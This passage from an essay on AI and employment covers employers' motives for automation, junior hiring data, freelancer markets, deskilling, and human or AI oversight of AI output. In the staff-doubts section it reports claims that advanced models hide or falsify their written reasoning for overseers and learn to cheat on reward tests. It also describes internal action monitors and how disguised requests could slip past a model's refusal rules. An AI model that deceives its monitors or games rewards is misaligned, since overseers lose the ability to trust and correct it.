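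Anthropic makes a similar argument in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to behave. The company says that power grabs have traditionally needed "many hands" and that replacing people with AI might remove an important check. It therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to.

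Both documents are mainly about extreme abuses of power. They are arguments about what AI would allow leaders to do, not evidence that anyone is automating for that reason. The same logic applies on a smaller scale to the executive with the unsafe pharmacy, who would need fewer people to agree with her if agents could repair, launch and maintain the service.

### Refusal can stop good decisions too

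The calculation is the same whether or not the project is a good one. The 5% who would expose a crooked scheme might also obstruct a necessary change. The OpenAI board that staff defeated was meant to keep the company's leaders in check. A chief executive who wanted to delay a profitable model because it was dangerous could face a similar letter from employees whose shares would lose value. Supporters of Project Maven could argue that better analysis of drone footage would help the military avoid killing civilians.

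A refusal at one company may also change very little. In early 2026 the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the department's classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns.

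If engineers lose some of their power to refuse, other people or systems could take it over. AI companies already have internal monitors. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's systems checks agents' actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. Another checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review the 50 or so most serious. These systems can check more than any team of engineers could read, but software selects what the few human reviewers see.

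Outside reviewers are harder for a company to overrule, though they depend on it for information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of what may go wrong. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors to speed up. That is a legitimate commercial concern, but it means the public has to take much of the review on trust. METR also can't stop a project by withholding its labour, though it can publish a warning.

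Regulators can stop a project if the law gives them the power and they know enough to use it. Some engineers want this. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. By September, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, according to the Korean forum post *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). They asked for government help because they didn't think they could control the speed themselves.

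Rules trained into a model could stop a dangerous request sooner than a regulator could, since Claude is present at every step of the work it does. Claude also has no job or income to lose by refusing. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice, whereas engineers may refuse for many different reasons. Every copy may refuse a dangerous request that the model recognises, although they may all help if the request is well disguised. Anthropic also writes the rules and trains the model to follow them, and its constitution covers only the main models it offers to the public. A company that wanted a more obliging model for its own use could try to train one. It is still unclear how reliably any model will follow such rules under pressure.

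### Staff doubts about the strongest models

AI companies now face a dispute of this kind. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could release their strongest internal models safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

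They are partly concerned about how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and receives rewards for passing tests, so it can learn to cheat if cheating earns rewards. Researchers used to check models by reading the reasoning the models wrote out before answering. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people watching. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

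Mills's sources are anonymous, and people with strong fears are more likely to talk to a reporter, so her article can't establish how common this view is. But some staff have said similar things under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He blamed commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible companies would get ahead.

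OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Some of Mills's sources still feared that executives would put profit first.

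The companies had already held back some models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks. The same month, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but was using heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory models. It isn't clear how far staff objections influenced either decision, since both companies also had their own test results to consider.

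Keeping a model inside the company protects customers from it but leaves fewer people able to object. A public release involves engineers, lawyers, sales staff and outside testers, and thousands of users soon discover the model's faults. Internal use requires little more than managers' approval and a willing team. If the model does more of the company's research, the company will need fewer researchers to agree to the next model.

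Employees have little formal power to fall back on. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public share sale, describes a structure in which a company set up by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and an independent trust elects most of the directors. Staff other than the founders receive a class of shares that carries votes only on "certain limited matters". The trust is meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, and it may listen to worried employees, but it doesn't have to.

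eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that Coxon didn't think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety, but feared that competition could push even a careful company to accept greater risks. On that view, an executive might overrule her engineers because she expects a competitor to launch first, even if she has no wish to depend less on them.

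## Who has been displaced so far

If employers' reasons for using AI affect which workers lose out first, hiring and pay records since 2022 should help us infer those reasons.

An employer who only wants to cut costs will give AI the tasks where it saves the most, based on labor costs and how well AI does the work, whether or not the staff could bargain or refuse. An employer who wants a stronger bargaining position will start with staff who have some power, such as union members and specialists who are hard to replace. Their pay may fall even if they keep their jobs. If expertise capture makes experienced staff easier to replace, employers will pay less for experience and might even prefer to hire juniors.

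Well-paid experts fit all three predictions, so losses among them would say little about motives. Losses among people with little power are more informative.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. The study follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time staff in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much a large language model could speed up or take over their tasks. Software development and customer service rank high, and construction ranks low.

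Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11%. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They had 89, which is 19% fewer. The same calculation gave 15% with data to July 2025, so the gap has kept growing.

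Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The youngest workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the totals. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed group and 6% overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

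Firms opened the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Since 2022 the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Most of those who lost out were never hired, so they won't appear in any count of layoffs. There may be exceptions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California that found some signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

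The way people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them with it. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The link was about a third as strong for people in their late twenties and faded further with age. Where people tended to use Claude as a helper, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

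Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from courses and manuals more easily than it replaces tacit knowledge. A new accountant knows the textbook rules, while one with ten years' experience also knows which clients' figures need a second look. Employment of experienced workers did grow faster in occupations that rely on practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on taught knowledge, but that link is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of workers with degrees.

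### Other explanations for the gap

Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected as soon as the first version of the study came out in August 2025. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and this gave firms another reason to stop hiring. Many jobs exposed to AI had also gone remote, and firms may be less willing to take on beginners they rarely meet.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed groups again, allowing for differences of this kind between occupations.

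| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. The measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which is hard to explain by rates alone.

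Adjusting for degrees makes a bigger difference. It halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. It isn't clear which figure is better. If AI hurts graduates' jobs because it is good at what degrees teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is closer to the truth. If young graduates have struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower figure is more accurate.

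Exposed jobs had also boomed early in the pandemic. Among young workers, they gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss returned exposed jobs to their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. The timing fits AI as a cause, though other things also changed after 2022.

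The result may not hold for the whole country, because the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap that opened between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. Following a fixed set of firms also leaves out new businesses, which may have hired some of the young people established firms no longer take.

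*Will AI Replace Juniors?* describes similarly mixed findings elsewhere. A German study found that young people's employment fell in exposed jobs, but the fall was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for remote work and the recession. A study of job adverts in 110 economies found that adverts for exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. AI has probably reduced junior hiring at some American firms, but nobody has established by how much.

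### Why juniors are an odd target

An employer who wanted to depend less on skilled staff would gain little by not hiring a 23-year-old applying for her first job in customer service. She can't stall an investment, take clients with her or refuse to sign anything. In Stole and Zwiebel's bargaining model, the employer would even have a reason to hire her, because spare staff who can step in weaken everyone else's bargaining position. A firm that cuts junior hiring loses those spare staff and depends more on its senior staff, unless AI can step in instead.

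These losses also look different from those between 1980 and 2016. In that period, automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid more than they could earn elsewhere, whereas first jobs seldom pay much of a premium.

If employers were using AI to weaken the bargaining power of skilled staff, pay in jobs exposed to AI should have fallen behind even for people who kept their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only weak evidence of this. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, and not just for the young. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that are most exposed. Employers could therefore have held down senior staff's total pay without the payroll data showing it.

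The bargaining motive could still explain the cuts if employers were planning far ahead. A junior engineer may become someone the firm can't do without in ten years, and giving her work to AI now avoids that dependence. But this explanation assumes that the firm won't need such an engineer by then, while lower cost explains the cuts without that assumption.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* reports a survey of managers at 1,435 German firms that provides a rough test of this motive. If managers wanted to stop depending on people who were hard to find, those who had struggled to recruit should have been more willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. The link was weak, and neither measure of recruitment difficulty was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

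The kind of work mattered more. Managers rated their likelihood of choosing AI at 3.2 out of 5 on average for standardised tasks, and about half a point lower for tasks that needed professional judgement. Even for standardised tasks, they rated the importance of having a person check the AI's results at 4.3 out of 5. Professional judgement is a large part of what gives skilled staff their power, so the answers suggest that these managers would use AI where they expect it to work, rather than where staff have the most power.

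### Experienced freelancers lose some of their advantage

If AI makes experienced people easier to replace, they should lose some of their advantage over cheaper competitors. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) found this on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short contracts. Their data cover 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

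Siddiq and Zhang predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win in each quarter, using four parts of her profile: her self-description, her education and past jobs, her record with earlier clients, and her hourly rate. A language model converted the written parts into numbers. The researchers then ran the prediction with all sixteen combinations of the four parts and averaged how much the result changed when they added each part. This measured how much weight the market put on, for example, a good record.

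They compared how these weights changed after ChatGPT's release in fields with different exposure to AI. They scored each field by the share of its tasks for which a language model could cut the time at least in half without loss of quality. Photography scored 0.02, accounting scored 0.20, and legal translation scored highest, at 0.80.

| Change in the most exposed fields, relative to unexposed ones | Since ChatGPT | Last four quarters |
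|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Weight of descriptions, credentials and record | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Weight of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of freelancers with higher rates | −3.2% | −7.9% |

The fall of 7.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four weights have to add up to the predicted number of contracts, so their total must fall when demand does. The stronger evidence is that the weight of price rose anyway and that freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their lead. Work also moved to cheaper freelancers, which suggests that price did not gain weight because clients took a high rate as a sign of quality. This shift was statistically significant only in the last four quarters. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes it as a 7.9% increase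 in contracts won by cheaper freelancers, but the figure measures the gap between the cheaper and the more expensive half.

Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles in March 2026, so they couldn't see the versions clients read in 2021 or include anyone who had since closed an account. They also included only people who won work in 2022, so the study can't show what happened to beginners who joined later, the group that fares worst in the payroll data.

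Clients in fields exposed to AI now seem to depend less on any one experienced freelancer. Expertise capture would have the same effect, but these clients didn't collect anyone's know-how. They and the freelancers could use AI models that other companies had trained on large amounts of text. The study doesn't show that clients wanted to depend less on freelancers, since someone who pays $30 instead of $60 for an adequate translation may only want to save $30.

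Employees are harder to replace than freelancers. A client who orders a translation can specify what he wants, check the result and never deal with the translator again. An employee learns her firm's systems and customers, handles problems that nobody specified in advance, and is expensive to replace. Her employer has also watched her work for years and doesn't have to judge her by a profile. Siddiq and Zhang accept that freelance work may be especially prone to this effect, but they think it could spread because ordinary employers also choose people by their credentials. The payroll data don't yet show it spreading, since experienced employees in exposed occupations have kept their jobs.

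### What employers say about job cuts

The Burning Glass Institute, an American organisation that studies the labour market, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers hadn't lost their jobs but were "not being hired in the first place."

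This agrees with the payroll data, but the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Their figures on job adverts are closer to a test of AI's effect. In the year to June 2026, the share of adverts for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy.

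Employers give conflicting accounts of AI's effect on hiring. In the German survey, 31% of firms expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years, and about 6% expected AI to increase it. For experienced staff, the shares were 25% and 10%. Nearly two-thirds expected no effect on either group. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises a survey of nearly 1,500 American executives and senior recruiters. Among employers that had at least explored AI, however, 46% said they had hired more beginners in 2025 and 13% said they had hired fewer.

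The Kentucky Chamber presents this as evidence that AI creates more entry-level jobs than it removes, but the 46% were describing their overall hiring, which could have grown for reasons other than AI. Both surveys also count firms rather than jobs, and one bank that closes its graduate scheme can remove more jobs than dozens of small firms add by each taking on one more trainee.

Some firms cut jobs before AI can do the work. In January 2026, *Harvard Business Review* published a survey by Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, specialists in business uses of AI, on layoffs that companies made because of AI's potential. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports that in a later study they advised employers against layoffs and hiring freezes until AI had delivered real value. Angelo (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Gartner of 350 executives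 at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but the reductions did not correlate with higher returns on investment. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, notes that some companies are cutting jobs anyway.

Dismissing staff before the AI works is weaker evidence for the strong claim about employers' motives than it first appears. An employer that wants to depend less on its staff should wait until the AI works, because if it dismisses ten of its twenty engineers before then, it depends more on the ten who are left. Excessive hope for the AI, pressure to save money or a wish to impress investors would explain such cuts better.

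Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* argues that technology executives attribute layoffs to AI because the stock market rewards companies for doing so, and estimates that 79% of "AI layoffs" have had nothing to do with AI. Gartner sells advice on these decisions, so its estimate needs some caution too. But blaming AI has an obvious appeal, because it lets a company look modern when admitting that it hired too many people or lost customers would make it look incompetent.

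The German survey gives some support to this suspicion. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and that expected another fall, 42% thought AI would reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with about 29% of firms with steadier or mixed results. Struggling firms may be using AI because they urgently need to save money. Their managers may also be blaming AI for the loss of jobs they could no longer afford.

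An employer that wanted to weaken its staff's bargaining power would also have reason to cite efficiency, because admitting its aim would alarm the workers it still needed. Employers' stated reasons are therefore poor evidence for or against this motive.

### Who will train the next experts?

A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money but trains nobody to replace its experts. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year, and senior lawyers spend time worth another $20,000 teaching her. She does $80,000 worth of routine work, such as checking contracts, so the firm breaks even. Once she is trained, other firms could hire her, so her employer can't recover the cost of training her later by underpaying her. The economist Gary Becker used this reasoning in the 1960s to argue that trainees must pay for general skills themselves, usually by accepting low wages.

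If AI can check the same contracts for $10,000 a year, the trainee's work is worth only that much to the firm, but teaching her still costs $20,000. Even if she worked for nothing, the firm would lose $10,000 a year. She would have to pay the firm to train her, and few 23-year-olds can afford that, even if the training would earn them over their careers much more than it cost.

The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo had already studied this exchange of work for teaching in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2017). In their model, an expert can't stop a novice from leaving, so he teaches her slowly and always holds back something she still wants to learn. At the start he teaches her just enough to produce about 37% of what a fully trained person would. In 2025 they turned to AI, which can do beginners' work and so leave a novice with less to offer in return for teaching. But it can also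 make experts more productive, which gives her more to gain by becoming one. An apprenticeship can survive if that gain is large enough and her work is still worth something while she learns.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automating early-career tasks affects the whole economy. In the model, young workers pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside older ones. A firm that automates these tasks considers its own savings but not the skills that future employers will lose, so firms together automate more than is good for society. Output rises at first, then growth slows as less skilled generations take over. AI assistants can make up for part of the loss by helping people who never learned the skills, though they may also give young people less reason to learn them.

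*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) compares AI with earlier technology. Cash machines and office software took over particular tasks but often left people other ways to enter the same occupation. AI often does the entry-level work through which people join an occupation, and today's beginners would later maintain complicated systems and run teams.

If firms train too few people, the remaining experts will have more power. Suppose ten hospitals each need a specialist who can repair an old type of scanner, and only six are left. Each of the six can threaten to move to a hospital that has nobody. The hospitals may all have stopped training people to save money, yet they would now depend on skilled staff more than before. None could easily have prevented this alone, because a hospital that kept training people would have paid for specialists whom the others could hire.

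The shortage may never come if AI can repair the scanners before the six retire. AI could also shorten training, and the customer-support assistant in *Generative AI at Work* helped novices most. The German managers expected to hire fewer experienced staff as well as fewer beginners because of AI, which would leave fewer employers competing for experts.

It is too early to tell whether experienced workers are becoming scarcer, because most of the people whom firms didn't hire after 2022 would still be in their twenties. One possible early sign in the ADP data is that real starting pay for older workers who changed employers rose slightly faster in AI-exposed jobs than in others. But the difference is small, and firms may have been hiring more senior people.

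## Why dependence on experts persists or returns

Even if AI learned to repair the hospitals' old scanners, someone would still have to catch its bad repairs, and specialists are the people most likely to do so. An employer that automates to depend less on skilled staff may not realize it still needs them until they have left.

### The person who watches the machine

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She wrote that engineers who see the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

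Operators who monitor an automated plant need skill to take over from it, but they no longer practise that skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth. After years of watching a machine, experienced operators may perform like beginners. They also take over only when something has gone wrong, so they face harder cases than they did when they ran the plant by hand, and they lack an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up that picture.

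Monitoring a machine is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks. The employer also bought the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

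Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. An employer may therefore need fewer operators but depend more on the skill of each one. The remaining operators also do not always give up their power. She reported that managers at one plant had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process back to manual.

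Her paper is an argument based on earlier research, and much of it concerns failures that leave people minutes or seconds to react. Software engineers have more time to read AI-written code, but many don't read all of it. In a survey of about 116 developers, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they read every line thoroughly before running it, and 99% had at least once accepted AI code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. About half of those with eight or more years' experience said they read every line, compared with about one in ten of those with less experience. The groups are small and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that firms rely on experienced staff to check AI's work.

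Experience can also make checking faster. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) describes a study of people who assign billing codes to medical records. An AI system that suggested codes made all of them more productive. Unlike the customer-support assistant, it helped experienced people more than novices, because experienced people could tell sooner whether a suggestion was right.

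### When AI checks AI

An employer could avoid depending on human checkers by having a second AI system check the first. This already works well where people have written down what counts as correct. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, gave 15 rules, such as that the page must be centred, to Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked it which ones were met by each of the small web games that students had programmed. On a test set of 20 games, its agreement with a researcher's marks was 0.96, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

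Mathematicians can go further by using proof-checking software such as Lean. It verifies every step of a proof written in its language, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one people meant to prove, just as the researchers had to decide what a correct game should do.

A second AI system that checks the first also has to use judgement when no written rule settles a case. Suppose the first system makes 10,000 decisions about insurance claims and gets 500 wrong. If the second catches 90% of the errors, 50 remain. But if the two systems learned from similar material, the second may miss errors because it would make the same ones. If it misses half of the errors for this reason and catches 90% of the rest, 275 remain. Using another company's model may reduce the overlap but won't necessarily remove it, since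 AI companies train their models on much of the same text.

Better models make fewer errors, which makes a human checker less necessary and less effective. A reviewer who reads 100 decisions a day will find about five errors a day if one decision in 20 is wrong. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, she will come across an error about twice a year, and she may be too bored to notice it. If each error costs the employer $5,000, paying her $100,000 a year to look for them makes no sense. If an error could kill a patient, the employer has good reason to keep her and find a way to keep her alert.

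### Skill that fades

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Deskilling here means a person's loss of skill through lack of practice, not the redesign of a job. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

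Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations without the software. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, though the true difference could be from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

AI may not have caused all of the fall in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might only have changed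 their habits. Detection on days with AI was also below the earlier rate, at 25.3%, though that difference could be due to chance. A busier schedule could have lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

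| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first period and the last in either group. One explanation they offer is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. But the study could have missed a loss, because three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last period, and the study lasted long enough for improvement from ordinary practice to offset one.

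A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of this kind of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and two of his co-authors called that study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to critics. Some of those critics, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), argue that doctors who practise one task less can give more attention to others, such as examining parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the software off.

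Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. Either remedy requires an employer to pay people to do work the machine could have done. Better software would make lost skills matter less on ordinary days, but it wouldn't help a clinic after a cyberattack shut down its computers.

### Skill that never forms

People who learn their work with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a set of tools for making a Python program do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

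According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

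Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the people who had AI into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
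| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are very small. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able programmers may simply have asked better questions. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, although Trio was new to them. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it gives little evidence of what they would have known a month later.

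Newer studies support the main result. Balepur and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short general examples. The students with the agent built more accurate games but understood their own code much less well. When all the students extended their games without the agent, those who had used it did not do much better than the others. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41% of the students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of their own program after 48 hours, compared with 4% of those who hadn't.

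But AI doesn't always get in the way of learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 school students in which an AI tutor raised maths practice scores by 48% while students had it, but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. In another trial it describes, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation, which is a large effect. An employer that wanted to keep training experts could therefore use AI as a coach, though its trainees would get less done while they learned.

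How much this matters at work is less clear. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of the practitioners surveyed named loss of skill as a challenge and 74% named over-dependence on AI tools. In another survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported fixing bugs and solving hard problems alone about as much with AI as without it. But with AI they reported having less control over the design of their code and more often losing track of what the code was supposed to do.

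Better models alone are unlikely to solve this problem. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that complete whole tasks to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because people no longer have to think about what to ask. But more capable agents would reduce the number of tasks for which people need the skill.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Experienced staff also know things about their own workplace that no general model could have learned. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of the 13 junior developers interviewed no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to write something or which software library to use, but they still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. Employers can get some of this knowledge into an AI system by recording how staff work, so their dependence on experienced staff should weaken as they record more, unless staff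 withhold what they know.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is often cited as proof that human know-how is hard to replace, because it went back on plans to use AI in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began to recruit people to work remotely on flexible terms, so that customers could always reach a human.

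*Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 workers"; Chum, 2026) reports that Klarna found it needed experts for complicated cases. The figure of 700 was an estimate of the assistant's workload, not a count of dismissals. Klarna kept using AI, however. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, and a year later *From returns to restaurant bookings* (Klarna, 2026) announced a personal assistant that can handle returns and book tables.

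Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had not considered everything relevant to its business, and let the 45 people keep their jobs. The reversal didn't commit the bank to keeping any other jobs, and it announced a partnership with OpenAI the same month.

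Neither company said that it had lost know-how it couldn't recover. Klarna's lower quality might have come from missing know-how or from AI that was not yet good enough, a problem later models may fix. The bank seems to have misjudged how many calls it would get, and it reversed its decision after a union challenged it. Both cases show that employers can overestimate what AI will do. They are weaker evidence about dependence on experts, because an employer can need many people without depending on any one of them. Klarna's flexible remote workers would have little power to bargain or refuse.

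### From staff to supplier

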